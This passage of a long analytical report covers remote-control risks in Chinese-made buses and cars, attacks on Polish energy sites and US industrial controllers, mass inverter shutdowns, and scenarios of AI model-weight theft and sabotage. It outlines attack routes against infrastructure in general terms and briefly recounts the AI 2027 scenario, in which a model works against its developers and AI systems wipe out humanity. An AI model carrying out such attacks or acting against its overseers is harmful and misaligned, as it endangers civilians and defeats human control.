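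The model probably overstates the effect of a real attack. It leaves out tow trucks and drivers who push a car aside or mount the pavement. It also treats every car from a manufacturer as connected and vulnerable, although many are too old or run different software. The effect also depends heavily on the time of day. If only ten cars per kilometre are moving in each lane at night, an attacker who stops all of them still falls short of the 13 needed.

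The model understates the disruption in one respect, because it counts only streets that are completely blocked. Partial obstructions also cause queues, and *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), a later simulation, found that traffic jams spread outward from the stopped cars. A city could therefore become very hard to cross well before it splits into disconnected areas.

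Chinese-controlled fleets are still far below the threshold in most Western countries. According to an article on the website of Australia's Senator Paterson, more than 265,000 Chinese-made electric and hybrid cars have been registered in Australia since 2019. That is little more than 1 per cent of the country's more than 20 million vehicles. The share is rising, and it may be much higher in some suburbs. Four of the country's ten best-selling brands in one recent month were Chinese. For now, a bus fleet bought from one manufacturer is a more realistic target than a city's private cars.

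### What a state would gain in a war

Blocked streets would hurt a country most in the first hours of a war, when reservists report for duty, units leave their barracks and civilians flee. Norway's transport ministry regards buses as part of its war preparations because the country may need them to evacuate civilians and carry troops (magyarbusz.info, 2026). Ruter has more than 100 Yutong buses, according to Newsday, and FTN News' *Norway Flags Cybersecurity Risk in Chinese-Manufactured Electric Buses* reports about 300 Chinese-built buses of all makes around Oslo.

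The effect would probably last days rather than weeks. Soldiers with heavy vehicles can clear a main road by pushing cars onto the verge. Repairing the fleet takes longer if an update has erased software that a vehicle needs to start. If a technician needs four hours to restore a bus, 20 technicians would need 60 hours of continuous work to restore 300 buses. They would also need a clean copy of the software, which perhaps only the manufacturer in the hostile country has.

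Supplier access avoids some of the difficulties that Maschmeyer identified in cyber operations. A manufacturer can test a malicious update on identical vehicles, so it knows what the update will do. It can then send the update to thousands of customers at once and use location data to choose which vehicles to stop. An outside intruder would seldom have all of these advantages. The attack could still fail if the target had removed the vehicles' SIM cards when the crisis began.

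A state would have strong reasons to save this attack for a war. After the first use, owners would disconnect whatever they could, and foreign customers would stop buying. China exports nearly eight million vehicles a year, according to supporters of an American ban cited in CBS News' *Slotkin, Moreno introduce bill intended to ban connected vehicles from China*. It would make sense for China to give up that trade for a few days of traffic jams only in a conflict that had already ended most of it, such as a war over Taiwan that drew in the United States and Europe. Even then, China might want to keep neutral countries as customers.

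Norway's security service, PST, also judged in 2026 that a direct Chinese cyberattack on China's own vehicle brands was unlikely, although it said Chinese cyber capabilities had grown. This judgement concerns China's intentions, which could change within weeks in a crisis, much faster than a city can replace its buses.

Other proposed attacks are more speculative. The article on Paterson's website quotes a warning that a manufacturer could make electric cars explode by turning off their battery protections. Neither Ruter nor Fortify Labs tried anything like this, and batteries usually have some protections that do not depend on software. Eavesdropping is more likely in peacetime, because it can go unnoticed and does not reduce the manufacturer's sales. Australia's security service has told ministers and officials not to hold sensitive conversations in their cars. Carscoops found nothing to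 suggest that China had asked its carmakers to spy abroad.

### Bans on Chinese vehicles

The United States has gone furthest in restricting Chinese and Russian technology in cars. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2025, and in effect since that March, covers the parts that connect a car to the outside world and the software that drives it automatically. It bans such software with Chinese or Russian links from the 2027 model year, and connection hardware with those links from the 2030 model year. Carmakers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell new connected cars in the United States from the 2027 model year, even if they build them there. But the rule applies only to vehicles of up to about 4.5 tonnes, so it doesn't cover city buses like the ones that worried Ruter.

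The Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026 would put restrictions into a statute, which would be harder for a later administration to drop than a department's rule. A Senate committee approved the bill on 22 July (Roll Call, *Bill to ban certain Chinese cars approved by Senate panel*, 2026). On 2 December its four main sponsors announced a deal with leaders of both chambers, which one sponsor, Senator Elissa Slotkin, called a deal in principle (CollisionWeek, *U.S. Lawmakers Reach Deal on Bill to Ban Chinese Vehicles*, 2026). Neither chamber had passed the bill by then, and the House planned to vote the following week.

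AutoSpies' *Congress Strikes Bipartisan Deal to Slam the Door on Chinese Cars*, which relays a CNBC report, says the ban would last 15 years and the Commerce Department could extend it five years at a time. It would also cover companies linked to Iran and North Korea, and any carmaker in which investors from the four countries hold 15 per cent.

The ownership limit shows how hard it is to define a dangerous supplier. Chinese-linked investors hold about 20 per cent of Mercedes-Benz, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Senate Panel Advances Chinese Vehicle Crackdown With Mercedes-Benz Stakes*. The company says that no shareholder owns more than 10 per cent and that the Chinese investors do not control its board. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate committee, warned that the bill needed substantial changes, as Li (2026) reported in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*.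 A shareholder with a tenth of a company cannot normally order its engineers to send out a malicious update, so testing who controls the update server and the signing key would address the risk more directly.

The bill's sponsors have both security and economic motives. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), they cite spying, but also subsidies, lost factories and unfair competition. These economic concerns, which may be sound, explain why the bill goes further than the risk of remote control alone would require.

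European governments have mostly taken narrower steps. Britain and Poland keep Chinese cars away from sensitive sites. After Ruter published its results, the British transport department and the country's cybersecurity agency looked into Yutong buses. The Danish operator Movia, which also runs Chinese buses, knew of no case in which anyone had deactivated one, Newsday reported. Movia said the problem affects all vehicles with this kind of electronics, not just Chinese buses, according to Fortune (2025). Norway began to assess vehicles from countries with which it has no security cooperation. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU restrict high-risk foreign suppliers in 18 critical sectors, with connected vehicles among the products it had in mind.

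### Rules for every manufacturer

The EU also has technical rules that apply to vehicles from any country. Since July 2024, two United Nations regulations have required manufacturers of all new cars, lorries and buses sold there to show that they manage cyber risks and protect their updates. Australia has no minimum standard yet and has only begun to consult the industry on one. Rules like the EU's make a repeat of the Jeep hack less likely, and they would have required BYD to consider the opening that Hreszczuk used. However, they rely on the manufacturer to keep attackers out, so a bus can meet them and still give its maker the access that Ruter found.

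A ban on certain countries' products addresses that gap but, as with cameras, does little against outside hackers. It also usually leaves existing vehicles on the road, which are the immediate problem in Oslo and much of Europe. Sustainable Bus points out that new Mercedes buses also receive over-the-air updates, so buying a European bus changes who has remote access but doesn't remove it.

A third option is to require that owners of important fleets can control the connection themselves. An operator could insist that its buses run normally without a SIM card, that no update installs until its own staff have approved it, and that updates reach a few buses before the rest. It could also keep a clean copy of the software in its own country for repairs. These conditions protect against a hacker, a dishonest employee and a government order, whatever the manufacturer's nationality. Vivek and colleagues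 recommend a similar protection for private cars, which is to divide them among separate networks. If a city's connected cars were split evenly among 20 networks, an attack on any one network would have less than a 10 per cent chance of splitting the city into disconnected parts.

For buses, local control is probably the better first step, since it works on vehicles a city already owns and costs much less than replacing them. It is harder for private cars, because few owners could judge an update and many would dislike a car without its connected services. A ban is easier to defend for cars, particularly in a country like the United States that has hardly any Chinese cars to replace. Ruter's experts warn that the simpler solution for buses will not be available for long. They compare the electronics of today's buses to those of a 2016 car, which have few links between systems and a single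 connection to cut. Newer buses with driver assistance and automated driving will depend on that connection much more.

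## Attacks on power, solar and water equipment

Power and water companies control many of their sites remotely because the sites are scattered and often unstaffed. At a waterworks, an industrial controller might start a pump when the water in a tank falls to two metres and stop it at four. The controller reports the level to a control room, where an operator can change the settings. An intruder who gains access to the controller can stop the pump, or raise the upper limit so that the tank overflows. The intruder may also be able to make the operator's screen show a normal level.

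A government with access to a rival's power, solar or water equipment can use it to make life harder for civilians during a conflict, or keep that access in reserve as a threat. Hackers tried to disrupt civilian life this way in Poland in the winter of 2025.

### Wind and solar farms in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's three national computer emergency teams, compares the attacks to arson because the hackers only destroyed things and never demanded a ransom.

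Each farm joins the grid at an unstaffed substation, which the local grid company monitors and controls remotely. The hackers got in through firewalls that anyone on the internet could reach and log in to with only a password. Companies in this industry often use the same password at several sites, so a single stolen password may have given the hackers access to many of the farms. CERT Polska could not confirm this because the hackers had wiped the firewalls' records.

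Many devices inside the substations still had their factory passwords. The hackers deleted the files on some controllers and loaded corrupted software onto others, which made them restart over and over. They also reset the devices that link the controllers to the grid company, then gave those devices new passwords and unusable network addresses to slow repairs.

The grid company lost contact with the farms, but the turbines and panels kept generating. A cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat had similarly cut the remote link to 5,800 wind turbines in Germany in February 2022. In Poland the hackers had enough access to interrupt generation as well, but CERT Polska reports that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the national grid.

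### Two heat plants

At the large heat plant, CERT Polska found suspicious activity going back to March 2025, when someone began exploring the network with a particular interest in industrial systems. It could not confirm that the same group attacked in December. On December 29, the hackers sent out a program to destroy the files on the plant's computers. The antivirus software missed it, but another security product had placed decoy files on the machines and blocked the program when it began to change them. This stopped the destruction on more than 100 computers. The hackers tried again that day with a modified version, which also failed.

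They used a cruder program against the manufacturer, and an AI model had probably written part of it. The program overwrote only part of each file, apparently to save time, but its method was so inefficient that overwriting the whole file would have been much faster.

Investigators took three months to reconstruct the attack that came closest to cutting off customers. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how hackers shut down equipment at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They first took over a mobile router at one of the wind farms. The router belonged to a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with equipment at many sites. A configuration error let any device on that network contact any other, so the hackers could reach a heat plant controller that still had its factory password.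 As far as CERT Polska knows, nobody had seen hackers use this route before.

The hackers studied the plant's network for a week. On the morning of the 29th they stopped several controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff began repairs at about 7.30, while the hackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and reloaded the programs from backups, and no customers lost heat or electricity.

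Maintenance was under way that day, so the plant first blamed a contractor's mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks. Without those, the shutdown might have passed for an accident, as some attacks elsewhere probably have.

### Who attacked Poland

Analysts disagree about which Russian agency was responsible for the attack. CERT Polska based its attribution mainly on the hacked servers and routers the attackers used. These largely matched the equipment of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear, which the FBI links to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The destructive programs slightly resembled those of Sandworm, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, but CERT Polska considered the resemblance too weak to support a conclusion. The security companies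 ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). ThePrint reports that other analysis pointed to Russian military intelligence.

On 13 July 2026 the European Union and Britain formally blamed Center 16 and imposed their first coordinated cyber sanctions on Russia, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. Russia regularly denies such attacks. CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller heat plant, but the same hackers very probably carried it out. The attackers entered through one of the damaged wind farms and used the same trick with passwords and addresses to delay repairs.

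According to ComplexDiscovery, the British government assessed that the attack could have cut off electricity to about 500,000 people, but Ormiston (2026), in *EU-UK sanctions target Russia over Europe-wide 'vast cyber campaign'*, writes that up to half a million could have lost their heating. The heating account fits the technical findings better because the large heat plant has roughly that many customers. It is still uncertain whether they would have lost heat, because the program the hackers tried to run there destroys computer files and does not directly control the boilers.

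### Undocumented radios in Chinese solar inverters

Attackers can also target a grid through rooftop solar equipment. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese solar inverters and found undocumented communication parts. Over the previous nine months they had also found undocumented parts, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. A hidden radio would bypass any firewall the owner had put on the connections they knew about.

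The report relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices they had examined. Nobody has released the parts, their software or a record of any messages they sent. No public evidence shows that the parts could switch off an inverter or that the Chinese government knew about them. A manufacturer might have added a radio for repairs, or bought a standard circuit board that happened to include one. The US Energy Department said that such functions might not be malicious but that buyers needed to know about them. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of stretching the idea of national security to smear China.

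A manufacturer can disable inverters remotely through ordinary supplier access, without a hidden radio. In November 2024, someone in China remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere. Reuters linked this to a commercial dispute between the Chinese manufacturer Deye and its American partner Sol-Ark. Outsiders may also be able to gain access. In 2025 the security company Forescout reported 46 new flaws in products from three leading inverter makers, two Chinese and one German, and showed that attackers could have used some of them to take over whole fleets of inverters.

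### What happens if a million inverters stop

A grid stores almost no electricity, so generators have to match demand constantly. In continental Europe they all turn in step and produce a current that alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz). If supply suddenly falls short, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. One household's inverter makes no noticeable difference, and thousands switching on and off at random largely cancel each other out. But if enough inverters switch off at once on the same command, the grid reacts as it would to the failure of several large power stations.

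If an attacker switched off one million home inverters while each was producing 5 kilowatts, the grid would lose 5 gigawatts. European rules require grid operators to keep enough fast reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of two of the largest nuclear reactors. The attack would exceed that by two-thirds.

The frequency *f* starts to fall at the rate

$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

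where *f*₀ is the normal 50 hertz, Δ*P* is the lost power and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning generators. If *E* is 1,500 gigawatt-seconds, a loss of 5 gigawatts lowers the frequency by about 0.08 hertz a second. At that rate it would reach 49 hertz, where grids begin to cut off some customers automatically to save the rest, in 12 seconds.

The reserves, which have 30 seconds to reach full power, slow the fall, and so does a small drop in demand as motors turn more slowly. If the reserves rise steadily to 3 gigawatts, and a demand of 300 gigawatts shrinks by 1 per cent for each hertz the frequency falls, it bottoms out at about 49.2 hertz and no one loses power. But on a sunny afternoon, solar panels may have displaced many of the spinning generators. If that cut *E* to 900 gigawatt-seconds, the low point would be about 49.0 hertz, and some districts could lose power. Forescout similarly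 estimated that an attacker would need to control 4.5 gigawatts to bring the European grid down to 49 hertz.

A million inverters would rarely produce 5 gigawatts, because roofs face different ways and clouds cover some of them. If average output were 60 per cent of the maximum, the loss would be 3 gigawatts. If, in addition, only 80 per cent of the inverters were online and 80 per cent of those accepted the command, the loss would be 1.9 gigawatts, well within the planned limit. Grid operators often have more than the minimum reserve available, and batteries can respond in under a second. An attack at night would achieve nothing because solar panels produce no power then.

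An attacker might also control far more than a million inverters. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese companies, said in 2025 that Chinese-made inverters were connected to more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity. A grid can fail because of voltage problems as well as frequency problems. Investigators traced the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to rising voltage, which made power plants disconnect one after another, and found no sign of a cyberattack. An attack on inverters concentrated in one region could cause local voltage problems even if Europe as a whole had enough power.

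### Iran-linked attacks on industrial controllers

Iran-linked hackers have tampered with equipment at many small utilities. In November 2023 a group called CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, began attacking controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics, and it compromised at least 75 devices. Newsmax's *Iranian-Linked Hackers Target US Water, Energy* (2026) reports that the hackers put an anti-Israel message on a controller's screen at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff ran the pumping station by hand, and the water kept flowing. Around the same time, an attack on Israeli-made equipment in County Mayo, Ireland, left about 180 households without water for two days. Neither place had any military importance, and the hackers seem to have chosen them because their equipment was Israeli-made.

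More recent attacks interfere with how the equipment works. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, April 2026, updated July 2026) reports disruption at local government, water and energy organisations since at least March 2026, just after the war with Iran began. The hackers found controllers open to the internet and connected to them with the manufacturers' programming software. They copied the project file, which holds a controller's instructions, and changed or deleted parts of it.

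One victim's altered file kept the equipment running but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns. At the waterworks with the four-metre limit, such a change could let the pump keep running without the alarm sounding. A few of the attacks disrupted operations and caused financial losses.

The hackers had many targets. In April, the internet-scanning company Censys counted more than 5,200 exposed controllers from Rockwell Automation alone, about three-quarters of them on American networks, according to Jacobs in *Iran-linked hackers are now targeting industrial controllers in US infrastructure*.

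The hackers began preparing long before the war. They had controlled some of the servers listed in the advisory since January 2025, 14 months before the first reported disruption. *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems* (Musheno, 2026) also describes months of preparation. In November 2026, Unit 42 reported that CyberAv3ngers had spent 18 months assembling tools for controllers from several manufacturers. *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) adds that the group rented more than 65 servers and installed genuine engineering software on them, so its connections looked like an engineer's normal work. The group's targets included British energy companies.

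In March, CISA's acting director said the agency had seen no rise in activity, but the April advisory said Iranian campaigns had recently escalated. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that by August, attacks on water utilities by suspected Iran-linked groups had increased support for stricter oversight and more funding.

### What AI added to attacks on Siemens controllers

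On 19 August 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that hackers were using AI to write programs for attacking a widely used family of Siemens controllers. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), says the hackers use commercial internet-scanning services to look for poorly protected controllers. The AI-written programs use freely available code to communicate with a controller and to read and change its memory. They are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools, so a security team may ignore them.

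According to the agencies, AI greatly reduces the time and expertise needed to develop such programs. A hacker once had to know, or find someone who knew, how a particular controller stores and exchanges data. An AI model can now write a first version from public documents and revise it after each failed test. The weaknesses are old, mainly exposure to the internet, poor passwords and known flaws that owners have not patched. Taking a controller off the internet therefore protects it from outside attack about as well as it did before AI. The advisory does not include any of the programs or explain how investigators determined that AI wrote them.

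The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies think the hackers were probably preparing for later disruption. Siemens refers more cautiously to a "potential" active threat. A hacker with a program that can write to a controller's memory still has to find out which value opens which valve. Hackers have to learn this separately for each plant, as they did during their week in the Polish network.

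Neither the agencies' advisory nor the press release from the NSA (2026) names a country or group as responsible. Yet *When AI Meets Industrial Control Systems*, from Anomali, a company that sells threat intelligence, claims the agencies confirmed that the hackers had suspected ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran is a reasonable suspect, since the July update to the earlier advisory had listed one of the same Siemens models among the Iranian hackers' targets.

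### Volt Typhoon and a war over Taiwan

The Iranian hackers damaged what they could reach, but American officials think China is saving Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities for a crisis over Taiwan. Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, told Congress in January 2024 that Beijing might disrupt pipelines, water, transport and communications to cause panic and make it harder for the United States to mobilise.

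The choice of targets supports this interpretation. American forces defending Taiwan would rely on Guam, where Volt Typhoon entered several networks, and military bases often buy their power and water from civilian utilities. A two-day power cut could delay ships and aircraft in the week they were needed most. The access may also be meant to deter intervention, since a president might hesitate if American cities could lose electricity as a result.

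The hackers also broke into the small utility that supplies electricity and water to Littleton, Massachusetts, and a neighbouring town. According to Dragos, which helped with the investigation, they were in its network for more than 300 days in 2023 and took information about its grid layout and operating procedures. Someone planning a power cut would need this information, which has little political value to a spy.

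China denies responsibility. In 2024, its national computer virus centre said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang and accused American agencies of inventing the link to Beijing. In April 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the hacking at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. The Americans present understood the officials to be linking the hacking to US support for Taiwan. This account relies on unnamed sources and their interpretation of ambiguous remarks. If the account is right, China may have wanted Washington to know about the access, since it could not act as a deterrent otherwise.

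It is unclear how much of the access remains. In July 2025 Kristina Walter, an NSA official, said the campaign had failed because the hackers had not managed to stay undetected in American networks. But early in 2026 Dragos, which sells protection against such attacks, reported that the group was still getting into American utilities. Both accounts could be partly true if defenders have removed the intruders they found and missed others. No agency has published a count of the networks still affected.

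### Whether such attacks decide wars

Known attacks on essential services have caused short, local interruptions.

| Attack | What customers lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Electricity for about 250,000 people | Up to six hours |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Electricity in part of Kyiv | 75 minutes |
| County Mayo, 2023 | Water for about 180 households | Two days |
| Lviv, Ukraine, 2024 | Heating in about 600 apartment buildings | About two days |
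| Poland, 2025 | Nothing | – |

The number for 2015 comes from ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*. Ukrainian engineers switched the power back on by hand in both attacks on the grid. The Lviv attack may have been the most cruel, because it came in January, when temperatures were below freezing.

Russia's later conduct is further evidence that such hacks have limited effects. Since October 2022 it has fired thousands of missiles and drones at Ukraine's energy system, which it would hardly need to do if hackers could achieve the same result. ASIS International quotes a *New York Times* report that Russia intensified its strikes on Kyiv's heating and electricity during the winter of the Polish attack to lower morale and force concessions. Those strikes have caused much longer outages than any hack, but Ukraine has continued to fight.

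This record may understate what a determined state could do. China has not used its access, and a government would probably save its best access for a major war. Hackers might also break equipment that takes a long time to replace, such as large transformers, which can take more than a year. No known cyberattack has destroyed a large transformer, but in a 2007 test at the Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its circuit breakers. Utilities may also find it harder to switch to manual operation as they automate more sites and employ fewer people who can run them by hand.

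Such attacks are more likely to help with a specific military task than to defeat a country. A blackout at one port could delay a convoy for two days, which might matter a great deal if an invasion fleet were already at sea. But Maschmeyer's research suggests that attackers would struggle to guarantee that a blackout would start at the right time or last long enough.

### Defences that worked

Decoy files saved the computers at the large Polish heat plant, and backups of the controllers' programs brought the smaller plant back into operation. At some of the wind and solar farms, the control computer escaped damage because it did not have the usual password and the hackers failed to guess the one it had. Polish grid companies also require substations to communicate with them through a simple serial link, which makes it harder for an intruder at a wind farm to get into the grid company's network.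 At one of the heat plants, though, the hackers got around the serial link through the mobile router, whose settings the grid companies' rules did not cover.

The American agencies' main advice is to take controllers off the internet. For Rockwell devices, they also recommend setting a physical switch on the controller to "run", which prevents anyone from changing the program remotely. This would block the kind of tampering that the Iranian hackers carried out, but engineers would have to visit the site to update the program, which is expensive for a utility with hundreds of pumping stations.

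A few of the damaged Polish controllers could have checked whether new software carried the manufacturer's signature, but nobody had turned the feature on. It might not have helped, because a flaw let attackers bypass it. CERT Polska now advises companies to treat private mobile networks with as much suspicion as the internet and to stop devices on them from contacting one another.

The most direct way to protect solar equipment is to limit what the manufacturer can do from abroad. In November 2024 Lithuania passed a law that bars Chinese companies from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations of more than 100 kilowatts. Owners can keep their Chinese inverters as long as someone else controls the connection. The law doesn't cover the much smaller inverters on private houses.

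## Scenarios of theft, sabotage and war between great powers

There is no public evidence that a state has stolen the weights of a leading American model or wrecked a rival's AI project. Any study of how such an act might lead to war therefore has to rely on written scenarios. Each scenario is a series of guesses, and vivid storytelling can make it seem more likely than it is. If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the whole scenario has a chance of about 17 per cent. But writing the steps down lets critics identify which ones they doubt.

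### The theft in *AI 2027*

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent.

By January 2027 OpenBrain has a model called Agent-2, which it keeps for its own AI research. Agent-2 triples the pace at which the company finds better ways to build AI. It is nearly as good at hacking as the best humans, and thousands of copies can work at once. OpenBrain shows it to the American government in February. Beijing already knows about the model from spies who have been inside the company for years, and orders them to steal the model's weights.

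The thieves rely on an employee with administrator access, who may be a willing helper, a victim of blackmail or unaware of the theft. The weights fill about 3 terabytes, and the thieves copy them in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. A monitoring program detects the transfer and triggers an alarm, but China gets the model. Russia also tries but fails because it has spent too little on placing people in the right positions.

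The American president responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little immediate damage because China has moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power into a guarded zone with no outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan to show they are serious. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and DeepCent hurries to get its stolen copy running.

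After the theft, neither side feels able to slow down. American officials consider strikes on Chinese data centres, and Chinese leaders consider moving against Taiwan, which makes most of the chips American AI companies use. In the autumn, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model is working against them. The main argument for continuing is that DeepCent is only about two months behind. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one ending in which the company continues and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity, and another in which it slows down and people keep control.

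### Which steps hold up

The break-in is one of the scenario's more believable steps, since a leading state's hackers could probably get in if the security ratings reported in December 2026 are right. The speed of the theft depends on the data centre's outgoing connection, which in the scenario can carry about 100 gigabytes a second. With a hardware limit of one gigabyte a day, the same 3 terabytes would take more than eight years to steal. RAND expects such limits only at SL4.

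It is harder to say how much China would gain. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a related story from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, puts DeepCent more than six months behind before the theft. A stolen copy of Agent-2 would briefly close that gap. But a month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which quadruples its pace of research. Even if DeepCent used Agent-2 as well as OpenBrain had, it would make three months' worth of ordinary progress each month while OpenBrain made four. It would also have far fewer chips. Both stories include the theft, but the second adds no independent support because the same group published them.

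China could stay close by stealing again. One of the five co-authors later called a second theft very plausible and said it had been a toss-up when they wrote the story. A reviewer of the draft thought China would probably steal the full weights of a later model too. The reviewer had lost some confidence in limits on outgoing data, because developers were making smaller models more capable and a thief might compress the weights further than expected.

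Whether China could make full use of a stolen model depends on its chips. Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design and that DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Bessent said in November that China's chip industry was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending his government's export policy, but Nvidia's chief executive believes Chinese companies smuggle its chips, which they would have little reason to do if their own were as good.

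The American response is the least plausible step in the scenario. When hackers stole millions of personnel files from the Office of Personnel Management, Washington blamed China but moved no forces. A theft of model weights would more likely lead to sanctions, criminal charges and secret hacking in return. The two countries would send forces towards Taiwan within weeks only if their leaders already believed that a few months' lead in AI could decide the balance of power. Most of the scenario's later escalation also depends on that belief.

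Kokotajlo and colleagues said their forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than after it, and thought the advances they set in 2027 might come up to five times slower or faster. In July 2025 they moved their median estimate a year and a half later, though they still regarded 2027 as a serious possibility. A delay gives American companies time to protect their model weights, but also gives China time to improve its chips.

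### Deterrence through the threat of sabotage

In *AI 2027*, the United States tries sabotage only after the model has been stolen. In the March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that states would threaten sabotage much earlier. They expect no great power to let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task, and use it to dominate everyone else.

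A threatened state could have its agents quietly spoil the rival's training runs. It could also openly hack the rival's data centres or their power supply, and bomb them if that failed. Because each side can do this to the other, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think both might hold back. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which each side can still destroy the other after being hit first.

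The argument has four premises: the first state to build superintelligence would either lose control of it and endanger everyone or gain overwhelming power; rivals can detect a dangerous project in time; they can stop it; and they would rather risk a conflict than lose the race.

A simple formula shows how these premises depend on one another. Let *q* be the chance that the project gives its owner dominance if nobody interferes, and *D* the damage this would do to the rival. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage prevents it, and *C* the expected cost of the sabotage, including any retaliation. The rival gains by attacking only if

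$$s\,q\,D > C$$

If *q* is 50 per cent and *s* is 80 per cent, *D* must be more than 2.5 times *C*. If sabotage works only 20 per cent of the time, *D* must be more than ten times *C*. The threat deters only if the state with the project believes its rival has reached this point. It must also believe the rival will leave it alone if it holds back, since otherwise it gains nothing from restraint.

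The larger *D* is, the more each side wants to win the race and the more reason its rival has to attack. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to study such a race in *The Manhattan Trap*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they concluded that the race would endanger international stability even more than the nuclear arms race did.

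### RAND's critique and the replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three RAND researchers, answered the proposal in the commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of them restated the central objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which says the basic threat "just isn't credible". Neither country could carry it out on the necessary scale without nuclear weapons. In the formula, ordinary weapons make *s* too small, and nuclear weapons make *C* enormous.

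Suppose an American project trains its model at ten equal sites and needs six months. If China destroyed three of them, the other seven could finish the work in about eight and a half months. The initial disruption might be greater than the lost capacity suggests, because engineers would have to reorganise a training run that relied on the missing machines. But China would have started a war with a nuclear power to delay the project by a few months, and the remaining sites would probably get better air defences.

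Sabotage can also make a rival try harder. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into a secret weapons programme. A state that lost a data centre might likewise move its AI work underground, where the attacker would find it harder to see.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether rivals can see these projects well enough even now. They might miss a real advance until it is too late, or mistake normal work for a threat and attack. A satellite can photograph a data centre's buildings and cooling towers, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A better training method is even harder to observe. Nuclear deterrence is easier because a missile strike is unmistakable and retaliation comes afterwards, whereas under MAIM a state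 has to act on a guess about what a project will become.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also doubts the proposal. He says it rests on the premise that the first country to reach superintelligence could use it to build even better AI and stronger cyber weapons, and then dominate the world. If other countries could catch up within a year, or protect themselves in the meantime, *D* would be much smaller and an attack much harder to justify.

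In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that a superpower would not stay passive in any case. They argue that the race itself creates the urge to sabotage, and that governments can only decide whether to manage it. They want measures that make the rivalry more stable. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* had suggested that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular steps.

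This is a fair answer to critics who find the idea reckless, because a frightened government would still have reasons for sabotage even if people refused to discuss it. It is a much weaker answer to RAND's objection, because a government may badly want to stop a rival's project but be unable to, and a rival that knows this has little reason to hold back.

Mueller later proposed another way to make the race less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War, and want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Missiles hidden in submarines made a surprise nuclear attack less tempting because enough of them would survive it. Spreading AI work over many sites, with spare parts and saved copies of the models, could have a similar effect. The plan conflicts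 directly with MAIM, which works only while both sides' projects remain easy to stop.

### Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf

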